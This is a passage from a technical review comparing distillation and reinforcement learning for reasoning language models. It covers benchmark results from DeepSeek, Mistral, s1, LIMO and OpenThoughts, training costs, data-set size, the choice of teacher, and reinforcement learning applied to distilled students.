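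The evidence that flexible reasoning is the cause is still limited. The student's answers are up to twelve times as long as those of the RL models, which leaves more room for changes of approach. Banning common words might also harm a model in ways unrelated to reasoning; banning equally common neutral words would help to separate the two effects. RL can sometimes produce this behaviour too. DeepSeek counted ten reflective words, including "wait" and "mistake", and found that they became five to seven times as frequent during the training of R1-Zero. However, that model started from a much larger base, whose pretraining data DeepSeek acknowledges contained a significant amount of reasoning text. RL may increase such behaviour only when the base model already shows it often enough to be rewarded.

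### A reversal at half a billion parameters

RL outperformed distillation in the smallest models tested. Zhuang, Ma and colleagues trained the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B in *A Technical Study into 0.5B Reasoning Language Models* (2025), published in 2026 as *Effective Learning for Small Reasoning Models*. They used GSM8K, which has about 7,000 grade-school arithmetic word problems for training. They distilled from an existing collection of step-by-step solutions to GSM8K problems and ran RL using GRPO with 16 answers per step.

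| Training | Base, MATH-500 | Base, GSM8K | Instruct, MATH-500 | Instruct, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 31.4 | 45.5 |
| Distillation | 10.0 | 18.7 | 15.2 | 42.3 |
| RL | 23.6 | 34.2 | 32.4 | 54.0 |
| Distillation, then RL | 10.6 | 29.6 | collapsed | collapsed |

(These runs updated all the model's parameters. The researchers could not extract answers from the untrained base model.)

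RL beat distillation from both starting points, and distilling first made RL less effective. Distillation halved the instruction-tuned model's MATH-500 score. RL alone had the highest scores on both tests, although the paper's conclusion praises combinations of methods.

Part of the base model's gain from RL may come from better formatting. The model initially gave answers that the test software could not read, and the RL reward included a point for correct format. Formatting cannot explain why distillation hurt the instruction-tuned model, which already gave readable answers. Alibaba had trained that model on many worked solutions, and distillation on a few thousand in another style may have replaced what it had learned with something worse.

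Zhuang and colleagues also tested Qwen3-0.6B, which Alibaba had distilled from much larger models. It scored 56.4 on MATH-500 and 74.5 on GSM8K, so half a billion parameters are not necessarily too few for distillation. Alibaba reports a MATH-500 score of 77.6 for the same model. Qwen3-0.6B has a different base and far more training data behind it, so the fairest reading is that RL beat one small, easy distillation set.

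### Mistral's comparison at 24 billion parameters

*Magistral* (2025), a report from the French company Mistral, challenges DeepSeek's conclusion more strongly. It compares three versions of Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model Mistral Small 3. The first was trained on reasoning traces from Magistral Medium, a larger model that Mistral had trained with RL and no distillation. The second was trained with RL alone, and the third with distillation followed by RL.

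| Test | RL alone | Distillation | Distillation, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 65.8 | 65.4 | 70.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 51.9 | 55.6 | 62.8 |
| MATH-500 | 95.4 | 93.2 | 95.9 |
| GPQA | 68.8 | 63.4 | 68.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 46.4 | 52.2 | 55.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 42.4 | 44.6 | 47.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (text questions) | 6.1 | 5.3 | 6.4 |

Mistral presents this as contradicting DeepSeek. RL alone did far better than DeepSeek's result suggested it would, but it did not beat distillation overall. The two score almost the same on AIME 2024. RL scores higher on MATH-500, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam (a set of expert-level questions), and distillation scores higher on AIME 2025 and both versions of LiveCodeBench. Combining the two gives the best score on every test except GPQA, where RL alone is 0.6 points higher.

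Two details of the set-up make the tie harder to interpret. Mistral chose the distilled checkpoint that scored best on AIME 2024, which probably inflates distillation's result on that test. It also started the distilled version from the instruction-tuned Mistral Small 3, and appears to have started the RL version from the same model. If so, this was not direct RL in the strict sense, since instruction tuning may already have taught the model something about solving problems.

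In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained several model families on the same questions. They found that RL usually beat distillation on pass@1, and that distillation followed by RL beat both.

### Why the experiments disagree

A distilled student's score depends on how good its teacher is and how much it learns from that teacher, while a model trained directly with RL relies on what it can discover for itself. AIME 2024 scores allow a rough comparison of the two methods.

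| Experiment | Teacher | Student | Best direct-RL model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 32B | 79.8 | 72.6 | 47.0 |
| Hu and colleagues, 32B | 79.8 | 61.2 | 50.6 |
| Mistral, 24B | 73.6 | 65.4 | 65.8 |

Mistral's student scored lower than R1's because its teacher was weaker. It finished 8.2 points below that teacher, about as far as R1's student finished below R1. Distillation beat RL by 25.6 points in DeepSeek's experiment but trailed it by 0.4 in Mistral's. Of this 26.0-point difference, 18.8 points come from Mistral's higher RL score and 7.2 from its lower student score.

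Mistral used a modified version of GRPO. Among other changes, it dropped the KL penalty and raised the upper clipping limit so that training could increase the probability of rare tokens faster. The higher limit came from the work on DAPO-32B. But DAPO-32B scored only 3.6 points higher than DeepSeek's model, which was trained from the same base, so a better algorithm is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

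The starting model probably matters more. Mistral reports that the 24-billion-parameter model in its related experiment scored 32.2 on AIME 2024 before RL. Hu and colleagues measured 16.8 for Qwen2.5-32B, and as little as 4.7 with a different prompt. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for about as many steps and on about as many answers as Qwen2.5-32B-Zero, though with a longer limit on answers near the end. R1-Zero started from the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3-Base and reached 77.9, compared with 47.0 for Qwen2.5-32B-Zero.

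Pretraining can greatly affect how much a model gains from RL, even at a fixed size. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applies RL to successive pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Early checkpoints barely improve, even with accurate rewards, while later ones improve more. Differences in pretraining may explain why DeepSeek's first 7-billion-parameter model failed and Qwen2-Math-7B succeeded. RL needs a model that already solves some of its training problems, not necessarily a large one, though DeepSeek's advice to use a large model is reasonable.

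The difficulty of those problems matters for the same reason, because GRPO needs groups that mix right and wrong answers. If a model has probability $p$ of solving a problem, a group of 16 answers contains both kinds with probability

$$1 - p^{16} - (1-p)^{16}.$$

At a success rate of 30%, almost every group is useful. At 1%, about 15% of groups are useful, and at 0.1%, fewer than 2% are. Distillation therefore has its greatest advantage on problems that the untrained model almost never solves. On easy arithmetic, a small model already has a fair success rate, so RL has many useful groups to train on.

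Mistral chose its problems with this in mind. It began with about 700,000 mathematics problems and had two models attempt them in turn, removing any that were too easy or that the models never solved. For the second pass, it used a 24-billion-parameter model that it had already trained with RL, to avoid discarding hard but solvable problems. Only 38,000 problems remained.

Distillation seems to benefit from more varied prompts. Mistral added many prompts from public collections when training its student, because it found diversity important at this stage. The content of the answers may matter too. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) proves, in a simplified mathematical setting, that a model trained only on ideal solutions searches inefficiently, and that training on the traces of an RL-trained model corrects this, as RL itself does. That would favour R1's long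 traces, which include false starts and recoveries, over the tidy arithmetic solutions that Zhuang and colleagues used.

The amount and quality of RL vary widely too. Hu and colleagues' three RL models and DeepSeek's all started from Qwen2.5-32B, yet their AIME 2024 scores range from 27.3 to 50.6. This 23.3-point spread is almost as large as the student's lead in DeepSeek's experiment. The result of comparing distillation with a single RL run therefore also depends on how good that run was.

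### Qwen models and uninformative rewards

Nearly all these experiments used Qwen models, whose scores can rise under RL even when the rewards carry no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 when correct answers were rewarded. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate that followed, reports that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and that Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025.

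Shao and colleagues base their explanation on GRPO's clipping rule. With random rewards, upward and downward pushes on a token's probability should cancel out on average, but clipping upsets this balance. Suppose clipping blocks any further push once a probability has changed by 20%. A token with a probability of 0.90 would have to reach 1.08 to hit the upper limit, which is impossible, so clipping blocks some downward pushes on it but never an upward one. Tokens that are already likely therefore tend to become more likely. According to *Spurious Rewards*, this strengthens habits from pretraining, including Qwen2.5-Math's useful habit of reasoning in computer code.

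Other researchers suspect memorisation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeats the experiment and also finds gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but little benefit, or even harm, for a Llama model. *Checking the Checkers* describes a more direct test, in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B saw the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. On a benchmark free of this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

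A third explanation is that a capable model, which is usually right already, produces few wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce. Supporters of this explanation argue that the clipping effect is too small to matter and that similar gains appear outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's outputs are and gives the model little information about which answers are right. The studies use different prompts, models and clipping settings, so the dispute remains open.

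The reported baseline may be too low, which would exaggerate the effect. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several RL papers with official or standardised results and found that some papers had reported them too low. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards* puts the discrepancy here at about 15 points, with a baseline of 49.4 against 64.3. If the higher baseline is right and the final scores stand, random rewards added about 6.5 points and correct rewards about 14.2. The 7.7-point difference between them is the same with either baseline and is a better estimate of what the information in the rewards contributed. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* also reports that, without any training, an irrelevant prompt raised the model's score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt.

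This problem cannot explain why students beat direct RL in the experiments by DeepSeek and by Hu and colleagues, because if anything it would have helped the RL models. It is a more serious concern for the half-billion-parameter study, where RL won on a Qwen model and MATH-500 was one of the main tests. It is less likely to have affected Mistral's near-tie, since Mistral Small 3 comes from a different model family.

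### What each method costs

Distillation appears to take far less compute than direct RL if the compute spent on the teacher is not counted. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned their student in roughly three hours on 16 graphics processors (GPUs), or about 48 GPU-hours. They estimate that direct RL on a model of that size typically takes more than 64 GPUs for more than 48 hours, which is at least 3,072 GPU-hours, or 64 times as much. At $2 per GPU-hour, the rate DeepSeek assumes for its own hardware, fine-tuning the student would have cost less than $100.

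DeepSeek's students trained on between 9 and 13 billion tokens, over two to three passes through 800,000 samples. DeepSeek does not report how long Qwen2.5-32B-Zero's answers were, but if their average length matched that of the samples in the students' training set, the RL run processed about 27 billion tokens. The model also had to generate all of those tokens itself, one at a time, whereas a student can process a finished trace in parallel.

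The teacher's own training changes the comparison. DeepSeek puts the cost of R1 at 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |

This leaves out earlier experiments on smaller models and the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens. A company that trains a teacher only to make students should count at least the 147,000 hours. If the teacher costs $T$, each distillation $D$ and each direct-RL run $R$, distillation is cheaper once the number of students exceeds

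$$n = \frac{T}{R - D}.$$

With Hu and colleagues' figures for $D$ and $R$, DeepSeek would need to distill 49 students to save as much compute as it used to train R1. Their figure for RL is a minimum, however, and DeepSeek's own RL run on Qwen2.5-32B probably took far more compute. R1-Zero used 101,000 GPU-hours to generate about 5.3 million answers, with 37 billion parameters active for each token. Qwen2.5-32B-Zero generated almost as many answers with 32 billion. If compute scaled accordingly, its training took about 85,000 GPU-hours, and DeepSeek would make up for the compute used on R1 with the second student. If its answers were shorter than R1-Zero's, the estimate would be lower and more students might be needed, but DeepSeek made six.

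Even this calculation assumes that the two methods produce equally good models. In DeepSeek's experiment, distillation used less compute and also scored higher. Nobody has shown how much more RL Qwen2.5-32B would need to match the distilled model's score of 72.6 on AIME 2024, or whether it could.

Most developers don't pay to train the teacher they distill from. DeepSeek published R1's weights, so anyone with enough hardware can generate traces without paying for its training. Mistral paid to train its own teacher, Magistral Medium, but wanted that model as a product anyway, and took some of the student's training data from correct answers the teacher had already produced during RL. A developer that already has the strongest model has no better teacher to distill from, so it has to pay for its own RL.

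## What small and large sets of reasoning examples achieve

A developer distilling a stronger model must decide how many of its answers to collect. DeepSeek used 800,000 samples, while Hu and colleagues used only 920 and beat the direct-RL models they tested. In early 2025, two other teams built competitive reasoning models from about a thousand examples, and a third later trained on more than a million.

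### Two models trained on a thousand examples or fewer

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the instruction-tuned version of the base model behind R1's 32-billion-parameter student. They gathered 59,029 questions, mostly competition mathematics, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write a reasoning trace for each. They removed badly formatted questions, then any that the 7- or 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model solved, which left 24,496. To choose the final 1,000, they repeatedly picked a subject at random and drew a question from it, favouring questions with long traces. They did not require correct answers, and their grader judged only 53.6% of the chosen traces correct. Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs.

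Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, trained the same starting model on 817 mathematics problems chosen from tens of millions. They discarded problems that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model could solve in a few attempts, then kept only those on which R1 and other strong models had low success rates. They collected solutions from human experts and several models, including R1 and its 32-billion-parameter student, and kept correct ones that were well organised, with long explanations of the hard steps and frequent checks of the work.

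| Model | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | – | 26.7 | – | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0 | 26.7 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1.1 (same questions, R1's traces) | 1,000 | 56.7 | 50.0 | 94.4 | 60.6 |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1 | 44.6 | 94.8 | 66.7 |
| R1's 32B student | 800,000 | 72.6 | 49.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | – | 44.6 | – | 85.5 | 73.3 |
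| o1 (OpenAI) | – | 74.4 | – | 94.8 | 77.3 |
| R1 | – | 79.8 | 70.0 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

Both small-data models beat o1-preview on the two mathematics tests for which o1-preview has scores, but they remain far behind the full RL-trained models. On AIME 2024, LIMO is 17.3 points below o1 and 22.7 below R1. The gap to R1's student is less clear. The student leads s1.1 by 15.9 points on AIME 2024, but the two are level on AIME 2025, even though s1.1 was trained on 1/800 as many examples. Muennighoff and colleagues also list the student's AIME 2024 score as 58.3 in a later table, without explaining why it differs from DeepSeek's 72.6. With the lower score, s1.1 is almost level with the student on that test too.

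Chance could explain some of these differences. The s1 scores come from single runs, which are especially noisy on AIME. Even the starting model's AIME 2024 score is uncertain. The s1 team measured 26.7, while Ye and colleagues measured 16.5, averaging 16 attempts per problem. Chance is less likely to explain the effect of changing the teacher. Replacing Gemini's traces with R1's on the same 1,000 questions raised the AIME 2025 score by 23.3 points, or seven problems.

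### Extending the reasoning with "Wait"

The s1 model writes a special marker when it finishes reasoning, then gives its answer. Muennighoff and colleagues found that they could prolong the reasoning by blocking this marker and adding the word "Wait", after which the model often checks what it has just written. In one example, it had counted two r's in "raspberry", but after "Wait" was added it reread the question and found three. They call this technique budget forcing, and it can also cut reasoning short by inserting the marker early.

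Adding "Wait" four times raised s1's score from 50.0 to 56.7 on AIME 2024, a gain of two problems, and from 26.7 to 36.7 on AIME 2025, a gain of three. The AIME 2024 score had levelled off by six additions, and blocking the end-of-thinking marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops. Adding "Wait" did not improve s1.1's score on either AIME, perhaps because the model had already learned to check its work from R1's traces. It may also help little when a model lacks a fact. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) bases its conclusion on tests of 14 reasoning models, with "Wait" added up to twelve times for R1's students and the Qwen3 models.

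### Does fine-tuning add ability or bring it out?

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that a model sees so much reasoning in pretraining that it already has the ability, and that fine-tuning "just activates it". Ye and colleagues propose, more specifically, that a few hundred examples are enough if the model acquired the necessary knowledge in pretraining and the examples show it how to use that knowledge in long, careful reasoning. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) draws the same conclusion from the s1 result.

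The answers in the examples need not be right. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained Olmo3-7B, an open base model outside the Qwen family, on traces from Qwen3-8B. They trained one version only on traces with correct answers and another only on traces with wrong ones. After 16 passes, the version trained on wrong answers scored 40.0 on AIME 2024, against 37.3 for the other, and the two were about level on AIME 2025. This is some evidence that the student was not learning new mathematics from its examples, since wrong answers should then have lowered its scores. However, a trace with a wrong answer may still contain many sound steps, and the teacher probably failed on harder problems, which may be better practice.

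The form of the reasoning matters much more. In *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), removing self-reflection from 12,000 traces lowered the student's AIME 2024 score from 34.0 to 5.0. This also shortened the average trace from about 11,600 tokens to 330, so the experiment does not show whether the student needed the reflection itself or only longer reasoning.

The starting model matters too. Ye and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on the LIMO examples. It has the same architecture and size as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct but had weaker pretraining in mathematics and code. It scored 10.0 on AIME 2024 and 60.4 on MATH-500, compared with 57.1 and 94.8 for the newer model. This fits their hypothesis, but it would also fit the opposite view, that the examples teach new skills, since a better-prepared model might learn those skills faster. They do not report the older model's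 scores before fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much the examples helped it.

Small sets do much less for smaller models. Training on Bespoke-Stratos, R1's traces for 17,000 questions, brought a 32-billion-parameter model to 63.3 on AIME 2024 but a 7-billion-parameter model to only 14.3. On AIME 2025, the 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1 scored 21.0 in Hochlehnert and colleagues' retest, while R1's student of that size scored 38.0 in Guha and colleagues' test. The near-tie between s1.1 and R1's student on AIME 2025 therefore seems specific to the larger size.

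The effect is not confined to Qwen. Guha and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100,000 examples, and its AIME 2025 score rose from 0.3 to 30.3. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from 8.0 to 41.0 on the same data. The two gained similar amounts, though Qwen finished ahead. That is a hundred times as much data as s1 used, but Olmo3-7B improved with far less. Kopiczko and colleagues fixed the number of training updates at 51,200 and varied how many examples shared them:

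| Passes | Examples | Olmo3-7B, average of AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 |

Much of this improvement came from students learning to finish their answers within the limit of 30,000 tokens, since an unfinished answer scores nothing. Students that had seen each example once finished only 24% of their answers. After 32 passes, they finished 89%. A few hundred well-learned examples can thus teach a model to finish answering problems it could already solve. More repetition doesn't always help, though. Qwen3-4B's score peaked at 29.1 after 8 passes and fell to 12.4 after 128.

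Each row of the table with more examples also has fewer passes, so the table does not show that 400 examples are as good as any larger set. In a related experiment with mathematics traces, Kopiczko and colleagues compared 400 and 1,600 examples at 16 passes each. With Qwen3-8B as the teacher, the larger set raised Olmo3-7B's average from 26.1 to 35.5. With the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B as the teacher, it made almost no difference (20.6 against 20.8). The 9 points added by the better teacher's extra examples are hard to explain if fine-tuning only brings out existing ability. Bringing out existing ability probably explains most of fine-tuning's effect on a strong 32-billion-parameter model, and less of its effect on models of 7 or 8 billion.

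### From thousands of examples to a million

The small-data teams also compared their sets with larger ones. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained on all 59,000 of their examples, the model scored 53.3 on AIME 2024, against 50.0 for the selected 1,000, but training took 394 GPU-hours instead of 7. Their 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −13.3 to +20.0 points, so the larger set could be much better. Selection helped at the smaller size, since 1,000 examples chosen at random gave only 36.7. But the researchers had to generate all 59,000 traces before they could choose among them.

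Ye and colleagues trained the same 32-billion-parameter model on LIMO's 817 examples and on 114,000 examples from an early OpenThoughts release. They report an average of 81.3 over AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and MATH-500 with LIMO, compared with 70.4 with the larger set. Guha and colleagues, who made the larger set, report an average of 83.7 on mathematics for their own 32-billion-parameter model trained on it. Which set appears to work better therefore depends on who trained and tested the model.

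OpenThoughts is an open project to find out which reasoning examples are best for training models. Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments, changing one step of the data-generation process at a time. For each variant, they produced 31,600 examples, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them, and averaged the model's scores on eight tests of mathematics, code and science. They kept the best option for each step before moving on to the next.

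The source of the questions made the largest difference, with 17.2 points between the best and worst sources of code questions. Using the two best sources gave an average of 41.3, compared with 36.4 when the same number of questions came from sixteen sources. Choosing questions that a language model rated as difficult, or answered at length, added 4 to 6 points over random choice. Sampling 16 answers to each question worked about as well as finding new questions, which makes a large set much easier to build. Discarding answers that failed a check did not significantly improve results. Mistral, by contrast, found that varied prompts were important when it trained its student.

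This step-by-step search can miss interactions between choices. Guha and colleagues found, for example, that some code examples also improved a student's science scores, but the advantage disappeared once they added science examples to the mix. They nevertheless combined the winning options into a set of 1.2 million examples and trained OpenThinker3-7B on it. The project's successive 7-billion-parameter students improved greatly:

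| Training set | Examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 14.3 | 12.7 | 31.8 |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 29.3 | 25.3 | 44.1 |
| OpenThoughts2 | 1 million | 60.7 | 38.7 | 47.0 |
| OpenThoughts3 | 1.2 million | 69.0 | 53.3 | 53.7 |

The last step added 14.6 points on AIME 2025 with only a fifth more examples, so better choices account for much of the progress. OpenThinker3-7B also beats R1's 7-billion-parameter student by 15.3 points on AIME 2025. The 20.5-point lead that Guha and colleagues report on GPQA Diamond is doubtful because it relies on a score of 33.2 for R1's student. DeepSeek reported 49.1 for the same model, and Guha and colleagues' own average over 43 runs was 48.8. Either figure reduces the lead to about 5 points.

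Training on the larger sets made the students less safe. On HarmBench, a collection of 400 harmful requests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave a fully harmful response 14.5% of the time. The rate was 36.8% for the student trained on 114,000 examples and 55.5% for OpenThinker3-7B. Guha and colleagues included no safety examples in OpenThinker3-7B's training set.

### The strongest model is not always the best teacher

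R1 was the teacher in most of these experiments. When Guha and colleagues replaced it with QwQ-32B, an RL-trained Alibaba model with about a twentieth of R1's parameters, the students improved. Students trained on QwQ-32B's mathematics traces averaged 44.2 over all eight tests, compared with 41.6 for those trained on R1's. For code traces, the averages were 44.2 with QwQ-32B and 42.3 with R1.

QwQ-32B averages 64.2 on twelve tests, slightly below R1's 65.3, though it scores higher on AIME. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus matches R1 on AIME 2024, at 76.0, and beats it on AIME 2025 by 68.0 to 60.0. Yet students trained on its mathematics traces averaged 49.0 on mathematics, while those trained on R1's averaged 64.8. As in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, the teacher's own score was a poor guide to how much the student learned. Guha and colleagues do not establish what makes QwQ-32B's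 traces better. Changing the teacher can also make little difference. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) replaced DeepSeek-V3.2 with the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the teacher, and the student's average went from 80.6 to 81.0 in a single run.

### Do returns flatten before the student reaches its teacher?

Even after 1.2 million examples, OpenThinker3-7B averages 8.9 points less than QwQ-32B.

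| Test | OpenThinker3-7B | QwQ-32B (teacher) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEEBench (Indian engineering entrance exam) | 72.4 | 69.9 | −2.5 |
| MATH-500 | 90.0 | 90.6 | 0.6 |
| HMMT February 2025 | 42.7 | 47.7 | 5.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3 | 62.7 | 9.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 53.7 | 65.0 | 11.3 |
| LiveCodeBench, June 2024 to January 2025 | 51.7 | 67.2 | 15.5 |
| Average of twelve tests | 55.3 | 64.2 | 8.9 |

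The student was still improving on many of the tests as the training set approached a million examples. Its scores had levelled off on MATH-500, where it matched its teacher, and on AMC 2023, where it scored 93.5 compared with the teacher's 98.8. Guha and colleagues leave open whether its scores on the harder tests would level off below the teacher's or eventually pass them.

Gains from adding examples can level off much earlier with a different training set. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* increased its training set from 16,500 to 88,900 examples. Llama-3.1-8B's average on five benchmarks rose from 71.8 to 79.7, but the last two increases in size added only 0.3 and 0.4 points. The larger sets added more examples of the same kind, whereas successive OpenThoughts releases also changed the questions and the teacher.

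A student can outperform its teacher on a narrow task. Guha and colleagues had R1 classify US Supreme Court opinions as conservative, liberal or neither, five times for each of 2,000 cases, and kept the traces that agreed with R1's majority answer. R1's accuracy was 73.9%. Training on the filtered traces raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 27.1% to 81.9%. Filtering the traces by expert labels instead of R1's majority answer raised the student's accuracy only slightly more, to 82.8%. As with R1-Dev3, filtering out many of the teacher's mistakes probably helped.

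### Small students and long traces

The smallest models can do worse with long reasoning traces than with short solutions. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, fine-tuned ten instruction-tuned models on answers to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. QwQ-32B-Preview wrote long traces and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote short solutions. Scores are averages over five mathematics tests:

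| Student | Long traces | Short solutions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | −4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | −7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | +1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | +13.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | −3.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | −0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | +3.7 |

In both families, the change comes between 3 billion and 7 or 8 billion parameters. Prior knowledge seems to matter as well as size, since a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics lost much less from long traces than a general model of the same size.

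Mixing long traces with short solutions worked better than using either alone. With one long trace for every four short solutions, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 45.9, which was 2.5 points higher than with short solutions alone, and Llama-3.2-3B averaged 35.1, which was 2.0 points higher. These gains are small given that the scores come from single runs. Li and colleagues also tried mixing answers from a large and a small teacher and got almost the same result.

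Three billion parameters is not a fixed threshold, however. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, trained students on far more data and found that smaller ones could benefit. They had Qwen3-235B-A22B answer each prompt twice, once with its reasoning mode on and once with it off, so that both sets of answers came from the same teacher. They then trained Qwen2.5 base models on one set or the other. With 1.3 million general-purpose prompts, the students scored as follows on mathematics problems without multiple-choice options:

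| Student size | Direct answers | Reasoning traces | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 17.7 | 22.4 | +4.7 |
| 1.5B | 24.1 | 43.7 | +19.6 |
| 3B | 39.9 | 55.4 | +15.5 |
| 7B | 45.0 | 66.3 | +21.3 |
| 14B | 53.6 | 74.7 | +21.1 |

When the training set was instead 300,000 mathematics prompts, reasoning traces lowered the 0.5-billion-parameter student's score by 5.3 points and raised the 1.5-billion-parameter student's by only 3.2. Small students probably need more examples, and a wider range of them, before long traces improve their scores. Li and colleagues trained their students for only two passes over 7,500 problems, which may have been too little training for the smaller ones to learn the format.

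### Spending the compute on a larger model instead

In Boizard and colleagues' comparisons, reasoning traces are 5 to 20 times as long as direct answers, so training on them takes more compute. The same compute could fine-tune a larger model on direct answers, which was usually the better option for multiple-choice questions. On multiple-choice general-knowledge questions, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on direct answers matched a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model with a fifth of the training compute. The saving was smaller on open-ended mathematics, where the 7-billion-parameter direct-answer model performed about as well as a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that took 1.6 times as much compute to train.

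Training on reasoning traces became competitive with training on direct answers for open-ended tasks at 7 billion parameters and above. Boizard and colleagues are inconsistent about how competitive it was, writing in one place that no reasoning student matched a direct-answer student trained with equal compute, and in another that reasoning students of this size were among the most efficient in both training and use. They also count only the compute used for fine-tuning. A developer who had to pretrain the larger model would need much more, and one who needed a model for a small device could not use it.

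Models trained on direct answers also had a lower best score at the sizes tested. On open-ended mathematics, the 14-billion-parameter model trained on them scored 53.6, slightly below the 3-billion reasoning model's 55.4. Developers can get much of the benefit of reasoning at a lower cost by training on both direct answers and reasoning traces. When Boizard and colleagues trained students on direct answers first and used reasoning traces for only the last 25 to 50% of the examples, the students kept most of the gain in accuracy. Shuffling the two together in those proportions gave a smaller gain, but the students still wrote short answers, so they were also cheaper to run.

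## Adding reinforcement learning to a distilled student

Besides learning from better examples, a student can improve through reinforcement learning (RL), which gives it problems and rewards its own correct answers. DeepSeek didn't apply RL to the students it distilled from R1, but it published their weights so others could try it. Most of the resulting experiments compare a student before and after RL, which removes many of the differences that complicate comparisons between released models.

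### Gains for R1's students

In 2025, Luo, Tan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley used RL to turn R1's 1.5-billion-parameter student into DeepScaleR. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the Skywork-OR1 models, trained from the 7- and 32-billion-parameter students, also with RL. The report also lists two models that other teams trained from the 7-billion-parameter student: AReaL-boba-RL, from Ant Research, and the model described in *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025).

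| Model | Size | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1's student | 1.5B | 28.8 | – | – |
| DeepScaleR | 1.5B | 43.1 | – | – |
| R1's student | 7B | 55.5 | 39.2 | 37.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 7B | 70.2 | 54.6 | 47.6 |
| Skywork-OR1-Math | 7B | 69.8 | 52.3 | 43.6 |
| AceReason-Nemotron | 7B | 69.0 | 53.6 | 51.8 |
| AReaL-boba-RL | 7B | 61.9 | 48.3 | – |
| R1's student | 32B | 72.9 | 59.0 | 57.2 |
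| Skywork-OR1 | 32B | 82.2 | 73.3 | 63.0 |
| R1 (the teacher) | 671B | 79.8 | 70.0 | 65.9 |

After RL, the 32-billion-parameter student scored higher than its teacher, R1, on both years of AIME but still trailed it by 2.9 points on LiveCodeBench. RL also narrowed the 7-billion-parameter student's gap to R1 on AIME 2024 from 24.3 points to 9.6. He and colleagues claim an average gain of 15.0 points over the three tests for the 32-billion-parameter model, but the scores in their results table give 9.8.

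Their score for the original 32-billion-parameter student on AIME 2025 is 59.0, 9.4 points above the Qwen team's 49.6. If the higher score is right, the student trails R1 by 11.0 points on that contest instead of 20.4, and its unusually large drop on new problems mostly disappears.

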